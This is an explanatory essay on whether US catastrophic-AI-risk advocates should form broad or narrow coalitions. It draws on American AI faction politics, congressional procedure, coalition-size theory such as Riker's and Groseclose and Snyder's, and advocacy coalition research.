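# Broad and narrow coalitions for reducing AI risk: what each gains and costs

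## The choice between a broad and a narrow coalition

Catastrophic-risk advocates are people and groups whose main aim is to prevent advanced AI from causing mass death, loss of human control or extinction. They want governments to regulate frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the companies that build them. In the United States, where most of those companies are based, the advocates are too few to pass such laws alone, and they disagree about whom to recruit. One option is a broad coalition, an alliance whose members differ widely in interests or ideology, such as labour unions, child-safety groups, consumer advocates, churches, and left-wing and right-wing populists. The other is a narrow coalition, an alliance of like-minded members with one or a few closely related demands. A broad coalition could bring votes, money and a stronger claim to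 speak for the public, but the advocates would have to share decisions with people who may care little about extinction.

### The advocates and what they ask for

The better-known AI safety groups include the Center for AI Safety, the Future of Life Institute, PauseAI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The field grew up close to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good through quantitative reasoning. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* says effective altruism supplied much of the field's early talent and money. For years, people in the field worked mainly inside AI companies, government offices and think tanks. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* lists President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, the UK's AI Security Institute and parts of the EU's AI Act among the results of that approach. The Trump administration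 has since rescinded the executive order.

The advocates' demands range from mild to drastic. Incident reporting would require companies to tell a public authority when a model causes or nearly causes serious harm. Audits would let outsiders examine a model and its safeguards. Licensing would require a company to get permission before training or releasing a powerful model. A pause would stop frontier development for a time, while a ban would stop it until some condition is met, usually proof of safety. On September 16, 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and 19 other organisations asked the leaders of the US Senate for a package from the middle of this range: binding government safety standards, mandatory independent audits, and freedom for the states to go further than Congress.

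Few people turn out for such demands. Transformer estimated that between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people attended the Stop the AI Race protest in San Francisco in March 2026. It also cited a 2025 Seismic Foundation poll in which existential risk ranked last among the public's worries about AI in every demographic group. In September 2026, Dan La Botz wrote in *Battle over AI Creates New Political Allies and Enemies*, published in International Viewpoint, that there was still no mass public response to the dangers of AI, though many communities were protesting against data centres.

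Many more people support limits on AI than campaign for them. In a web poll of 1,004 likely voters in March 2026, 69 per cent wanted to prohibit superintelligence, AI vastly more capable than humans, until someone proves it safe. The figure comes from the organisers of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), who were campaigning for that prohibition, so it may well be too high. Even if support were much lower, sympathisers would still far outnumber activists.

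Their presence in Washington is thin too. In *The flood*, Anton Leicht, who writes on AI policy, counted "only a handful of advocacy organisations" there. Money is less scarce. Anthropic, itself a frontier company, gave $40 million to Public First Action, a nonprofit whose network backed candidates of both parties in the 2026 midterm elections (Gage 2026, *The AI factions*).

### The possible partners

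Kate Gage, who directs the Higher Ground Institute, sorts American AI politics into six factions. In the edition of November 6, 2026 they are:

- AI Safety, where most catastrophic-risk advocates belong. This faction wants binding rules for frontier companies now, and wants both parties to own the issue.
- AI Ethics, whose members concentrate on harms such as bias and discrimination. They have influence but spent nothing on the elections.
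- AI Populists, among them tech workers, teachers' unions and Democratic donors, who locate the problem in who controls AI and not in the technology.
- MAGA Populists, conservatives from Donald Trump's base. The American Conservative's *How AI Is Splitting the Right* gives their worries as lost jobs, the power of a tiny elite, and the effects on families, children and local communities.
- Pragmatists, who shape the text of bills and stay out of campaigns.
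- The Tech Right, chiefly venture capitalists and AI executives. They expect abundance from AI, think regulation entrenches incumbents and helps China, and want one federal law in place of many state laws. On most questions they are the advocates' opponents.

This is one analyst's classification, and Gage warns that positions shift quickly. The institutions that advocates might seek as allies also don't fit neatly into it. According to the September edition, Gage's *The AI Factions*, teachers' unions finance an AI Populist group, while the building trades want the construction jobs that data centres bring. Churches and child-safety groups have members on both the left and the right.

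The factions differ most deeply in what political scientists call policy core beliefs, a group's basic views on a policy field, such as how serious the problem is, what causes it, and who should act. According to Gage, "safety" means extinction risk to the AI Safety faction, bias and discrimination to AI Ethics, and the protection of children to MAGA Populists, while the Tech Right sees the word as a cover for regulatory capture, where rules serve the firms they govern. Groups can therefore favour tighter control of the same companies but disagree about why. In a March 2023 letter, the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. Some of the sharpest criticism came from researchers working on AI's social harms. According to Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, they objected that the letter dwelt on speculative risks and disregarded harms the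 industry was already causing.

### Three meanings of "broad"

People who argue about broad coalitions often mean different things by "broad". A coalition can have many members, members who differ from one another, or an agenda that covers many issues. These don't always go together. A union of a million nurses is large, but its members have much the same interests, and a group of three people can take up many issues.

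A coalition can be large and very mixed yet have a narrow agenda, as a statement of October 2025 shows. Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported that the signers included Prince Harry; Steve Bannon, once Trump's chief strategist; and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of AI research. The 30-word statement contains one demand, a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and strong public support. The signers did not need to share a reason for supporting it, since the preamble, which CBS News quoted, names fears ranging from economic obsolescence and lost civil liberties to human extinction.

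In March 2026 the Future of Life Institute, which had organised that statement, announced the Pro-Human AI Declaration with a similarly mixed group, again including Bannon. Unions, evangelical leaders and progressive groups endorsed it. The declaration keeps the prohibition on superintelligence, but as one of 33 principles under five themes. *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (Hardin, 2026) highlights its refusal of legal personhood for AI, labels on AI-generated content and criminal liability for some executives. Seven principles come under "Keeping Humans in Charge", the theme nearest to catastrophic risk. Most of the others concern issues such as monopolies, childhood, privacy and legal liability.

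So the agenda had grown enormously, while the kinds of members had hardly changed. This risks what is usually called priority dilution, a fall in the share of a coalition's effort and demands that goes to catastrophic risk as it adds other issues. Counting principles is a crude way to measure dilution, because a coalition could print 33 demands and spend nearly all its time on one.

The September letter to the Senate falls between these two. Its signers included Consumer Reports, Common Sense Media, the conservative Institute for Family Studies and the Center for AI Safety's political arm, but they made only three demands, all about frontier AI. They said further safety rules for children's chatbots also deserved Congress's attention, but did not make those rules a demand.

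### Four degrees of alliance

Coalitions also differ in how tightly they bind their members. The loosest form is parallel work, in which groups press for similar things without negotiating an agreement, and any group can stop when it likes. For example, *Tell Congress*, a petition from Design It For Us, a youth group active on online child safety, makes demands that a catastrophic-risk group could also have made. It calls for safety standards, auditors embedded in the companies and power for regulators to block dangerous models.

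Groups that sign a joint letter only have to agree once, on one text. Design It For Us also signed the September letter, so the same groups can be linked in more than one way at a time.

A campaign on one bill requires more of its partners, because bills change as they move through the legislature and the partners must keep deciding what they will accept. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to strip a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. Opponents of the moratorium ranged from Senators Elizabeth Warren and Bernie Sanders on the left to Steve Bannon and Senator Josh Hawley on the right, and they shared the simple position that it should be rejected.

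The tightest form of coalition is a standing organisation with its own money, staff and name. Guardrails Alliance, for example, is a political action committee (a body that raises and spends money on elections) that draws on employees of AI companies, the American Federation of Teachers and the American Association of University Professors, according to Gage. Partners in such a body have to settle questions that nobody foresaw when they joined.

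The degree of alliance matters because the risks do not all grow at the same rate. Agenda capture, in which partners take control of what a coalition demands or is willing to accept, is hardly possible with a letter that everyone has already signed, but it becomes a real possibility once the coalition has a budget and a board. Reputational spillover, a change in how a group is seen because of whom it appears with, may result from a single statement signed by two groups.

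### How American laws pass and fail

In each chamber of Congress, the House of Representatives and the Senate, the leadership sends a new bill to a committee, which can amend it, approve it or leave it alone. Most bills get no further. The rest need a floor vote, a vote of the whole chamber, and the majority's leaders control the schedule. In September 2026 the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, opposed a moratorium on AI development and said the companies were responsible for making their products safe. Saunders (2026) noted in *AIPolitics 29* that the AI bill House leaders put on the calendar the same week dealt with who pays for data centres' power supply.

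In the Senate, 60 of the 100 members must agree to end debate before most bills can come to a final vote. A party seldom holds 60 seats, so an ordinary bill usually needs support from both parties. Some budget bills can pass by simple majority through a procedure called reconciliation, which is one reason supporters of the state-law moratorium put it in such a bill. Both chambers must approve the same text, which the president then signs or vetoes. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber.

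Political scientists call a coalition minimal winning if it wins but would lose if any one member left. Exactly 60 senators voting to end debate would be an example. An oversized coalition has more members than it needs to win, as the 99 senators did in July 2025. Advocacy groups have no votes in Congress, so they contribute through the legislators they can influence. One well-placed union or church network may influence more legislators than a dozen small nonprofits.

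Since a bill can fail at any of these stages, whether a coalition is trying to pass or block it matters a great deal. A blocking coalition is united by opposition to a proposal, and its members may want quite different things instead. An affirmative coalition must agree on one proposal and get it adopted.

Much AI regulation has started in the states, but the federal government can still intervene. In Utah, a frontier AI bill by the Republican legislator Doug Fiefia died in the state Senate in 2026 after a letter from the Trump administration, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). A more general tool is preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same matter. A bipartisan House draft of June 2026 would have preempted state AI laws for three years, and a safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of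 advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

Preemption often comes through bundling, which means putting provisions on different issues into one bill or platform. In September 2026, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would let the federal government block unsafe models and would also override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). A narrow group that cares only about catastrophe might accept that trade, but a coalition that includes child-safety groups with state laws to defend would find it much harder to accept. Two days after that report, ARI and its co-signers told the Senate not to trade strong state laws for weaker federal standards.

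### The main positions

Advocates commonly propose four approaches to coalitions. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First wants a broad coalition. McCoy told Transformer that AI safety will never match the industry's money and influence unless it allies itself with constituencies that have power of their own. Leicht prefers narrow expert advocacy, arguing that a popular movement would drift from catastrophic risk and fall under others' control. A third group wants a wide membership focused on a single issue. Felix De Simone, organising director of PauseAI US, told Transformer that the group welcomes people with any worry about AI if they accept its proposed solutions, and MIRI has also called for a single-issue coalition. Others would keep many separate organisations, each with its own cause and audience, and have them cooperate where their aims overlap.

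A broad coalition usually involves frame extension, which means widening a movement's message to cover concerns that matter to potential allies but were not originally the movement's own. McCoy expects the protests that matter to be about jobs, surveillance, children and data centres. PauseAI US recruits from much the same worried public, so its disagreement with McCoy is over what newcomers should be allowed to add to the movement's demands. Leicht doubts that anyone could stop newcomers from adding demands once they have joined in large numbers.

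## How many allies are needed to win

If every new partner brings new demands, advocates have a reason to stop recruiting once they have enough support to win. The political scientist William Riker generalized this idea in *The Theory of Political Coalitions* (1962). His size principle holds that people build coalitions only as large as they believe they need to win. Later researchers mostly found that winning coalitions are larger than this, and some of their explanations apply to campaigns for AI rules.

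### Riker's size principle

Riker drew on game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide. Gianluca Damiani (2026), in *Looking for "a genuine science of Politics"*, lists the assumptions behind the principle:

- The game is zero-sum, so the winners gain exactly what the losers lose and the prize is fixed.
- The winners can divide the prize among themselves as they please.
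- The players are rational, by which Riker meant that they choose the larger payoff.
- The players have perfect information, so nobody has to guess who will join or defect.

A five-player game in Damiani, *The Development of Positive Political Theory*, shows why extra members are unwelcome under these assumptions. A coalition of three takes 30 points, 15 from each of the two losers, so its members get 10 each. A coalition of four can take only 20 points from the one loser, so its members get 5 each. If all five join, there is nobody to take from and everyone gets nothing. Any three members of a coalition of four would therefore do better by expelling the fourth.

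Riker's evidence came mainly from American history. After the War of 1812 the Federalist Party almost vanished, and nearly every politician belonged to the Democratic-Republicans. When Andrew Jackson became president in 1829, nearly everybody claimed to support him, so supporting him brought little advantage. Riker read Jackson's quarrels with members of his own party as an effort to shrink the coalition to the size it needed to win. The episode fits the principle, but Riker picked his own cases, so it is a weak test.

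Critics soon attacked the theory too. In 1971 Robert Butterworth pointed out that the fourth player in such a game would give up points to avoid expulsion. If that player gives 6 points to each of the other three, it ends up with −13 instead of −15, and they get 11 each instead of 10. Riker replied that Butterworth had in effect let three players share 33 points when the rules capped them at 30. Kenneth Shepsle then showed in 1974 that coalitions of three, four or five could all support the same stable payoffs, so Riker needed further assumptions to predict a size. According to Russell Hardin's *Hollow Victory* (1976), the principle is valid only for a very restricted class of games.

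As in Butterworth's example, a member who fears exclusion may accept bad terms to stay, and a small catastrophic-risk group inside a large alliance could easily be in that position.

### Tests of the principle

The principle held up best in the laboratory. Miller and Oppenheimer (1982) reported in *Universalism in Experimental Committees* that experiments with small committees had tended to produce minimum winning coalitions, while real legislatures dividing up local benefits often formed coalitions that included everyone.

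Parliamentary governments also fit the theory poorly. In *Minority Governments in Western Democracies* (1973), Herman and Pope examined 207 governments and objected that every theory of coalitions they knew assumed a majority, though parties can govern without one. Counts from that year by Herman and Pope and by Taylor and Laver indicated that not much more than a third of post-war coalition governments were minimal winning coalitions.

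In the US House of Representatives, 218 votes make a majority when all 435 seats are filled. Aldrich, Ramjug and Whyman (2024), in *Power and Policy in Congress*, studied final-passage votes from 1881 to 2021 and note that bills usually pass with considerably more than 218. They attribute this to members comparing the bill only with existing law when they vote on final passage. A member who wanted a tougher AI bill and one who wanted a milder bill may both vote yes if each prefers the bill to no change.

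Aldrich and colleagues also asked which members form the core of these majorities. Since the mid-1990s, a bloc of 218 centred on the middle of the majority party has predicted the votes better than a bloc centred on the middle of the whole House. A campaign may therefore gain more from allies who can influence the majority party's mainstream members than from allies who can influence the same number of moderates.

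### Why winning coalitions grow

Riker himself gave one reason why leaders seek more support than they need: they may not know who will defect. He imagined 101 voters, with two loyal blocs of 48 and five people belonging to neither. Each bloc needs three of the five to reach a majority of 51. Neither can be sure who will accept its offer, so a bloc with the resources approaches four or five.

Spare promises of support can greatly raise the chance of getting enough votes. Suppose each senator who promises to support an AI bill has a 90 per cent chance of keeping the promise, independently of the others. With exactly 60 promises, the chance of getting 60 votes is about 0.2 per cent, but with 70 promises it is about 91 per cent. But senators seldom decide independently. If a party leader can persuade 15 of them to break their promises, ten spare promises from the same party give little protection,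 and a few from the other party may be worth more.

A second reason is that a bill must clear several hurdles. In *Pivotal Politics* (1998), Keith Krehbiel argued that the decisive legislator is usually the one whose vote ends a filibuster (prolonged debate used to block a Senate bill) or overrides a veto, rather than the one who completes a simple majority. In the model, according to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, the median legislator proposes a bill, which must then get past these decisive members.

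If the 100 senators are ranked from most to least willing to regulate frontier AI companies, the bill has to be acceptable to the 60th. More willing senators will normally vote for it too, because it moves the law in their direction. If the president vetoes it, the 67th senator becomes decisive, and supporters also need 290 votes in a full House. The decisive senator's position also affects the choice of allies, because a group that appeals only to the 30 most willing senators cannot supply the missing votes, however large it is.

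Barry Weingast explained oversized coalitions in another way, through universalism, the practice of giving every legislator a share. In *A Rational Choice Perspective on Congressional Norms* (1979), Weingast considered legislators who each want a project for their own district. A project brings its district a benefit *b*, and all N districts split its cost *c*, which is smaller than *b*. If bare majorities rule and every possible majority is equally likely, a legislator's chance of being in the winning one is

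*a* = (N + 1) / 2N,

which is slightly more than one half. Only the winners' projects go ahead, so each district pays *ac* whether it wins or loses. Its expected gain is

*a*(*b* − *ac*) + (1 − *a*)(−*ac*) = *a*(*b* − *c*).

If everyone's project goes ahead, each district gains *b* − *c* for certain, nearly twice its expected gain under bare majorities. With 101 legislators, a benefit of 10 and a cost of 6, each district gains 4 under universalism and can expect about 2 under bare majorities. Legislators who don't know which side they will be on should therefore prefer a rule that includes everybody.

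The evidence that Congress works this way is mixed. *Universalism and the Electoral Connection* (Stein and Bickers, 1994) found only weak evidence that federal programmes spread their benefits to all districts. Frontier AI rules also have no obvious equivalent of a local bridge or road. Weingast's reasoning better fits the groups in a broad coalition. If none of them knows whose issue negotiators will drop, each may want a promise that every issue stays. That promise keeps the coalition together by making the agenda broad, even if the partners would have accepted a narrower one had they known their own issue was safe.

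Supporters may also need spare votes after a law passes, because opponents can try to undo it in a later session. A law is harder to undo than an executive order such as President Biden's, since repealing a law takes the same steps as passing one. But Congress can cut a regulator's budget, and an unfriendly administration can enforce the rules weakly. Lasting support therefore matters most for rules that need inspectors and money every year.

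However, a large coalition isn't always durable. Improta (2023) cites research showing that minority governments are not generally less stable than other governments.

### How a larger coalition can cost less

Riker assumed that extra members leave the winners with less. Groseclose and Snyder (1996) showed in *Buying Supermajorities* that extra members can make a coalition cheaper. In their model, two sides compete for legislators' votes. The side that wants a new law makes its offers first. The side defending existing law sees those offers and then has the last chance to break up the coalition.

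Let W be the most that the defender will spend, where spending includes all the pressure the defender can apply, such as advertising, campaign help and changes to other bills. This definition is safer than one based on campaign contributions alone, which Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder (2002) argue are mainly a form of political participation and consumption rather than a way of buying policy.

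Now suppose a bill needs 60 votes in a chamber of 100, and the members don't care about the bill itself. They accept the better offer, but stay with the bill's supporters if the two offers are equal.

With exactly 60 supporters, the defender has to flip only one member and can spend all of W on whoever is cheapest to flip. To be safe, the supporters must offer every member W, which costs 60W in total.

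With 61 supporters, the defender has to flip two. An offer of W/2 to each member is now enough, because flipping any two would cost the defender W. The total falls to 61 × W/2, or 30.5W.

In general, a coalition of 59 + *k* members forces the defender to flip *k* of them. Each member must be worth W/*k* to win back, so the total is

W(59 + *k*) / *k* = W + 59W/*k*.

The second term shrinks as *k* grows, so each additional member lowers the total.

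| Members in the coalition | Members the defender must flip (*k*) | Offer to each member | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 1 | W | 60W |
| 61 | 2 | W/2 | 30.5W |
| 64 | 5 | W/5 | 12.8W |
| 69 | 10 | W/10 | 6.9W |
| 79 | 20 | W/20 | about 4W |
| 100 | 41 | W/41 | about 2.4W |

The supporters make equal offers because, if some members were cheaper to win back than others, the defender would go after those, and the supporters would have wasted the extra they offered the rest.

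Even the cheapest coalition costs more than twice W, the amount the defender would spend. A campaign with fewer resources than the frontier companies can't win by outbidding them, so it needs legislators who already want the bill. If the defender had to spend W/20 to change each supporter's vote, a coalition of 79 would be safe without any offers from the campaign, because flipping the 20 members needed to block the bill would use up all of W. Advocacy groups can help by making a vote against the bill politically riskier, for instance by persuading a legislator's constituents to care about it.

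### When extra members cost more than they save

The savings depend on members' being nearly indifferent. If each of them dislikes the bill and wants compensation *c* just for supporting it, each offer rises to *c* + W/*k*, and the total becomes

(59 + *k*)(*c* + W/*k*).

Each new member still lowers the offers that everyone else needs, but must now also be compensated. If *c* is a tenth of W, the cheapest coalition has 83 members and costs about 11.8W. If *c* equals W, the cheapest coalition has 67 members. A bare 60 is cheapest only when *c* is more than 29.5 times W.

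The calculation also assumes that supporters can cut their offers into ever smaller pieces. This works for money but often not for an exemption from an audit rule. Suppose the smallest concession any member will accept is worth W/10. Adding members then lowers the total cost until the coalition reaches 69, when it costs 6.9W. Each further member adds W/10 without reducing anyone else's offer, so a coalition of all 100 would cost 10W. On the other hand, a single clause can sometimes satisfy many legislators. A guarantee that states may keep their child-safety laws, for example, could please dozens of senators.

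*Buying Supermajorities in Finite Legislatures* (Banks, 2000) later showed that one of the theory's original conditions for a bare majority was wrong. Groseclose and Snyder accepted the error in their reply, *Vote Buying, Supermajorities, and Flooded Coalitions* (2000), and repaired the result by also assuming that the winning side doesn't make offers to every member of its coalition. They still expected bare majorities to be rare.

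The order of moves is more controversial. Gene Grossman and Elhanan Helpman asked in 2001 why one lobby should be able to make all its offers before the other responds. Groseclose and Snyder's answer is that a new bill has to beat existing law, so the defender can wait and respond. *Buying Supermajorities in the Lab* (Fehrler and Schneider, 2019) analyzes a three-member chamber in which both sides move at once. When members were nearly indifferent, the average predicted coalition fell from 3 members to 2.25. Spare votes were still useful, but less so because neither side could make the last offer.

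Fehrler and Schneider also ran the first laboratory test of the model, with 162 students in Zurich playing the lobbies. Computerised legislators voted for whichever option gave them more. In the version closest to the original model, 82 students competed over seven legislators, and one lobby moved first.

| Value of winning to the defender | Each legislator's dislike of the change | Predicted winning coalition | Average winning coalition | Rounds the first lobby won |
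|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.5 | 7 | 5.8 | 80% |
| 12 | 19.5 | 4 | 5.1 | 73% |
| 60 | 0.5 | 7 | 6.6 | 66% |
| 60 | 19.5 | 6 | 6.2 | 49% |

Winning coalitions were larger when the defender had more at stake and smaller when the legislators disliked the change, as Groseclose and Snyder predicted, but the exact sizes they predicted were often wrong. The students bought more than a bare majority even where four votes would have been cheapest, and the first lobby lost many rounds that it could have won. When the defender valued winning at 180, the theory predicted that the first lobby could not profitably win, and it never did. When both lobbies moved at once, the four average coalition sizes were closer together, between 4.9 and 5.8. The experiment supports the basic reasoning about spare votes much better than it supports any formula for how many to buy.

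### From legislators to advocacy groups

These studies all concern legislators, parties or students playing the role of lobbies. Advocacy groups in an alliance differ from them in ways that change how many allies are needed to win.

Groups work through legislators, so ten organisations that reach the same 20 senators may add almost nothing to one another's influence. A new ally's value depends on whether it can bring in legislators whom the existing allies can't, especially senators who could supply the 60th vote.

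The prize is also different, because in Riker's game every extra winner leaves less for the others. A law that prevents an AI catastrophe protects union members and churchgoers alike, and a million more supporters wouldn't weaken that protection. Riker's reason for expelling surplus members therefore doesn't apply to safety itself.

It does apply to much of what partners ask for in return. If a partner wants a weaker audit rule, everyone who wanted the stronger one loses something. A regulator that must also police chatbots for children has less time for frontier models unless its budget grows. Lobbyists' time with a senator's staff is limited too. Other requests require little or no concession. Catastrophic-risk advocates may already favour protection for whistleblowers at AI companies, for example, so an ally who asks for it takes nothing from them. Partners who accept the existing demands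 require the fewest concessions, because they broaden the membership without broadening the agenda.

Groseclose and Snyder's reasoning about spare votes also applies to groups, though less exactly. Suppose an AI bill is six senators short and only one child-safety organisation can bring them in. That organisation can demand almost anything, and the companies can put all their effort into offering it a separate deal. If a church network could bring in the same six, neither partner could demand as much, so a coalition with spare partners may have to concede less to each. But this works only if the partners can replace one another. If the church network instead reaches different senators who are also essential, adding it creates a second group that can hold out.

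### When to stop adding allies

Let *p* be the chance that a bill passes and *v* the value its advocates place on passing it. Assume for now that failure leaves things as they are and has a value of zero. A new ally is worth having if adding it, and making the concessions it wants, raises *p* × *v* by enough to justify the extra time and money needed to run the larger coalition.

Suppose a bill is worth 100 to its advocates and has a 20 per cent chance of passing, for an expected value of 20. A union federation would raise the chance to 30 per cent but wants changes that reduce the bill's value to 80. The expected value would rise to 24, so the advocates should accept. Another group would then raise the chance to 33 per cent but wants changes that reduce the value to 70. The expected value would fall to 23.1, so the advocates should decline unless the group will accept smaller changes. They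 could still welcome its support for the bill as it stands.

Nobody can measure these numbers accurately, but comparing them shows what advocates would have to believe to justify another concession, and why groups with the same information may disagree. Someone who thinks only a strict licensing law would prevent disaster will believe most concessions remove nearly all of *v*, while someone who values incident reporting as a first step will accept many more.

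The simple version does not always hold. A new ally may drive away legislators or provoke stronger opposition, so *p* can fall even if the ally asks for nothing. A weak federal law may also be worse than no federal law if it overrides stronger state laws. In that case *v* is negative, and a better chance of passing makes matters worse.

The third complication is that extra votes change the outcome only when they bring the total to a threshold. Moving from 42 senators to 46 does not pass a bill, so an ally who brings four may look useless alone. But four such allies could raise the total to 58, and a fifth could take it past the threshold of 60. Advocates who judge each ally separately may therefore stop too early, and would do better to compare sets of allies that could plausibly reach 60. Once a coalition is safely past that number, four more senators add very little unless the president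 threatens a veto.

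## Which allies hold compatible beliefs

A campaign for frontier AI rules may last through several Congresses, so advocates need partners who will stay after the first defeat or compromise. The advocacy coalition framework, which the political scientists Paul Sabatier and Hank Jenkins-Smith developed in the 1980s, is an influential account of which partners are likely to stay. Its main claim is that shared policy core beliefs can hold groups together for years, even if they disagree about much else.

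### Three levels of belief

The framework deals with conflicts within one policy field in one place, such as AI policy in the United States. The participants include legislators, officials, companies, campaign groups and researchers. Participants who share beliefs and coordinate form an advocacy coalition. *Coalitions, coordination, and contestation* (Wesche, Dütschke and colleagues, 2025) describes coordination as adjusting political strategies to fit what others are doing for a shared goal. Two groups that divide a list of senators between their lobbyists are coordinating, even if they have never signed anything together.

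Sabatier and Jenkins-Smith sorted beliefs into three levels:

- Deep core beliefs are basic values that apply in every field, such as how far the state should intervene in the economy.
- Policy core beliefs apply to one field. In AI policy they include whether advanced AI could cause human extinction, and whether companies or governments should decide how much risk is acceptable.
- Secondary beliefs concern the means, such as how often auditors should inspect a model or how large a fine should be.

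Deep core beliefs are the hardest to change and secondary beliefs the easiest. In the theory, policy core beliefs hold a coalition together because they are specific enough for a group to tell which side of a new bill it is on, and they outlast any one bill. A coalition can compromise on the size of a fine, but it will struggle if half its members stop believing in the danger. Researchers using the framework recommend observing a policy field for at least a decade, since they expect beliefs to change slowly and allies to stay much the same.

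Beliefs can still change through learning. Sabatier and Jenkins-Smith expected opposing coalitions to learn from each other mainly when the conflict is moderate, the evidence is measurable and experts from both sides meet in a forum with professional standards. Leicht, in *A Coalition For The Future*, describes a roughly similar meeting at The Curve, a conference in Berkeley. In late 2025 it brought safety advocates together with accelerationists, who want AI to develop as fast as possible. Many of them discussed a bargain in which safety advocates would get federal safety rules for frontier models and accelerationists would get preemption of state AI laws. Few of the people Leicht spoke to would have turned it down. But many had opposed each other over SB 1047, a 2024 California AI safety bill, and wondered whether the other side would keep its word.

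### The devil shift

Such suspicion may be an example of the devil shift, the tendency to see opponents as stronger and more malicious than they are. Sabatier, Hunter and McLaughlin named it in 1987 in a study of environmental disputes at Lake Tahoe. Weible and Nohrstedt (2012) connect it with the limits of human attention, which lead people to filter what they learn through their beliefs. Someone sure of being right may attribute an opponent's position to bad motives. People also tend to remember defeats better than victories, which makes their opponents look more powerful.

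The devil shift can make a possible ally look like an enemy. For instance, an AI ethics researcher may see warnings about extinction as industry marketing, while a catastrophic-risk advocate may see the researcher's doubts as indifference to human survival. Researchers have also described an "angel shift", in which people think too well of their own side, and this may lead an advocate to trust a new partner too quickly.

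Some suspicion is justified, however. In a commentary on the American right, UnHerd (2025) predicted that accelerationists would eventually call for superficial guardrails while quietly continuing business as usual. That prediction could be an example of the devil shift, or it could be accurate. To tell which, one would have to compare the accelerationists' reputation with independent evidence of their aims and power.

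### Whether shared beliefs predict alliances

Newspaper debates about American climate policy fit the framework well. *Advocacy Coalitions, Beliefs and Climate Change Policy in the United States* analysed 1,410 statements in the Wall Street Journal, the New York Times and USA Today. Organisations fell into three coalitions according to whether they thought humans were changing the climate, put ecology before the economy and wanted government regulation. Their views on particular policies, such as cap and trade, did not divide them this way. But the study measured public statements, and organisations that say the same thing may never work together.

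Even when allies agree, it can be hard to tell why. *Coevolution of Networks and Beliefs in U.S. Environmental Risk Policy* distinguishes two explanations: groups may choose partners who already share their beliefs, or partners may come to think alike by working together.

Kammerer and Ingold (2025), in *The Hierarchy of Beliefs and Coordination*, tried to separate the two with data on 79 organisations involved in Swiss climate policy from 2004 to 2022, though not all took part in each of the three rounds. Surveys showed who worked with whom. To measure beliefs, the researchers coded what the organisations wrote in public consultations, and counted a pair as like-minded if its similarity was in the top quarter for that round. They then modelled statistically how the two networks changed together.

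Shared beliefs clearly predicted coordination. The estimate implies that, other things being equal, an organisation was about three times as likely to choose a like-minded partner as one that was not. Kammerer and Ingold found no evidence that organisations preferred partners they saw as influential. They consider the results strong support for the importance of beliefs, because Swiss politics encourages opponents to cooperate.

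The results gave less support to the idea that policy core beliefs matter most. In separate models, secondary beliefs predicted coordination at least as well, with an estimate of 1.38 against 1.18 for policy core beliefs, a difference well within the margin of error. Alliances also changed considerably. Only about 10 per cent of the working relationships that existed in 2004–05 or 2010–11 existed in both rounds. Between the second and third rounds, the figure was 36 per cent. Some of this turnover may reflect changes in which organisations took part, but these figures give little reason to think that a typical partnership lasts a decade.

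Other researchers give perceived influence a larger role. According to Kammerer and Ingold, organisations in fields with little conflict have been more likely to seek powerful partners, whereas beliefs matter more where conflict is high. American AI politics is full of conflict, so beliefs should matter there. Wesche and colleagues, who reviewed 45 publications on the framework, also emphasise trust and access to resources.

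### Why new policy fields may be different

AI policy is a new field, and beliefs may be a poorer guide to alliances in new fields. In *Analyzing Beliefs and Coordination in Nascent Policy Subsystems*, Ingold, Wiedemann and colleagues (2025) studied three new policy issues in Switzerland. They surveyed 22 organisations about fracking in the canton of Neuchâtel, 47 about food waste and 37 about antibiotic resistance. For each issue they divided the organisations into two groups by policy core beliefs, then asked which others each organisation worked with closely. The table gives the share of possible partnerships that existed.

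| Issue | Group, by policy core beliefs | Partnerships within the group | Partnerships with the other group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fracking | Larger (16) | 34% | 27% |
| Fracking | Smaller (6) | 27% | 20% |
| Food waste | Larger (32) | 29% | 20% |
| Food waste | Smaller (15) | 17% | 25% |
| Antibiotic resistance | Larger (30) | 19% | 14% |
| Antibiotic resistance | Smaller (7) | 14% | 11% |

Ingold and colleagues conclude that coordination in new fields doesn't clearly follow beliefs. That may be a little too strong, since five of the six groups worked more with their own members than with outsiders. But the differences were small, and the sixth, the smaller food waste group, worked more with outsiders.

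The fracking case is the most encouraging for a broad coalition. Only six of the 22 organisations, all green or left-wing, had strongly environmental core beliefs, yet 18 fell into the group that favoured restrictions on fracking. Many organisations therefore supported the environmentalists' policy without sharing their reasons.

Ingold and colleagues give three signs of a new field: the issue has only recently reached the political agenda, few or no policies deal with it, and there is no agreement on which level of government is responsible. Frontier AI policy in the United States shows all three to some degree, and the fight over preemption is largely about the third. *A Three‐Stage Model of the Maturation of Nascent Policy Subsystems* (Garic, 2025) cites research in which loosely connected groups turned into coalitions with more distinct beliefs as a field matured. Advocates may therefore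 be able to make alliances now that will be harder to make later.

A new issue can also become part of an older policy field, and then it tends to inherit that field's coalitions. If Congress came to treat frontier AI mainly as a labour question, for example, unions would draw in their usual opponents as well as their allies. *How New Issues Become Polarized*, by Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, studies how partisan conflict entered American AI policymaking, which had at first looked bipartisan.

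### What the possible allies believe

*The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) compares a text by MIRI with the research philosophy of the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which studies AI's present harms. MIRI warns that a superintelligence whose goals conflict with human welfare could wipe out humanity. It blames AI laboratories and researchers for not taking the problem seriously, and wants governments to jointly halt or strictly regulate development. DAIR seeks justice for marginalised communities and wants them to help decide which technologies get built. Both accept that society may refuse to build a technology. But one text can't represent a whole camp, and many catastrophic-risk advocates would settle for much less than MIRI wants.

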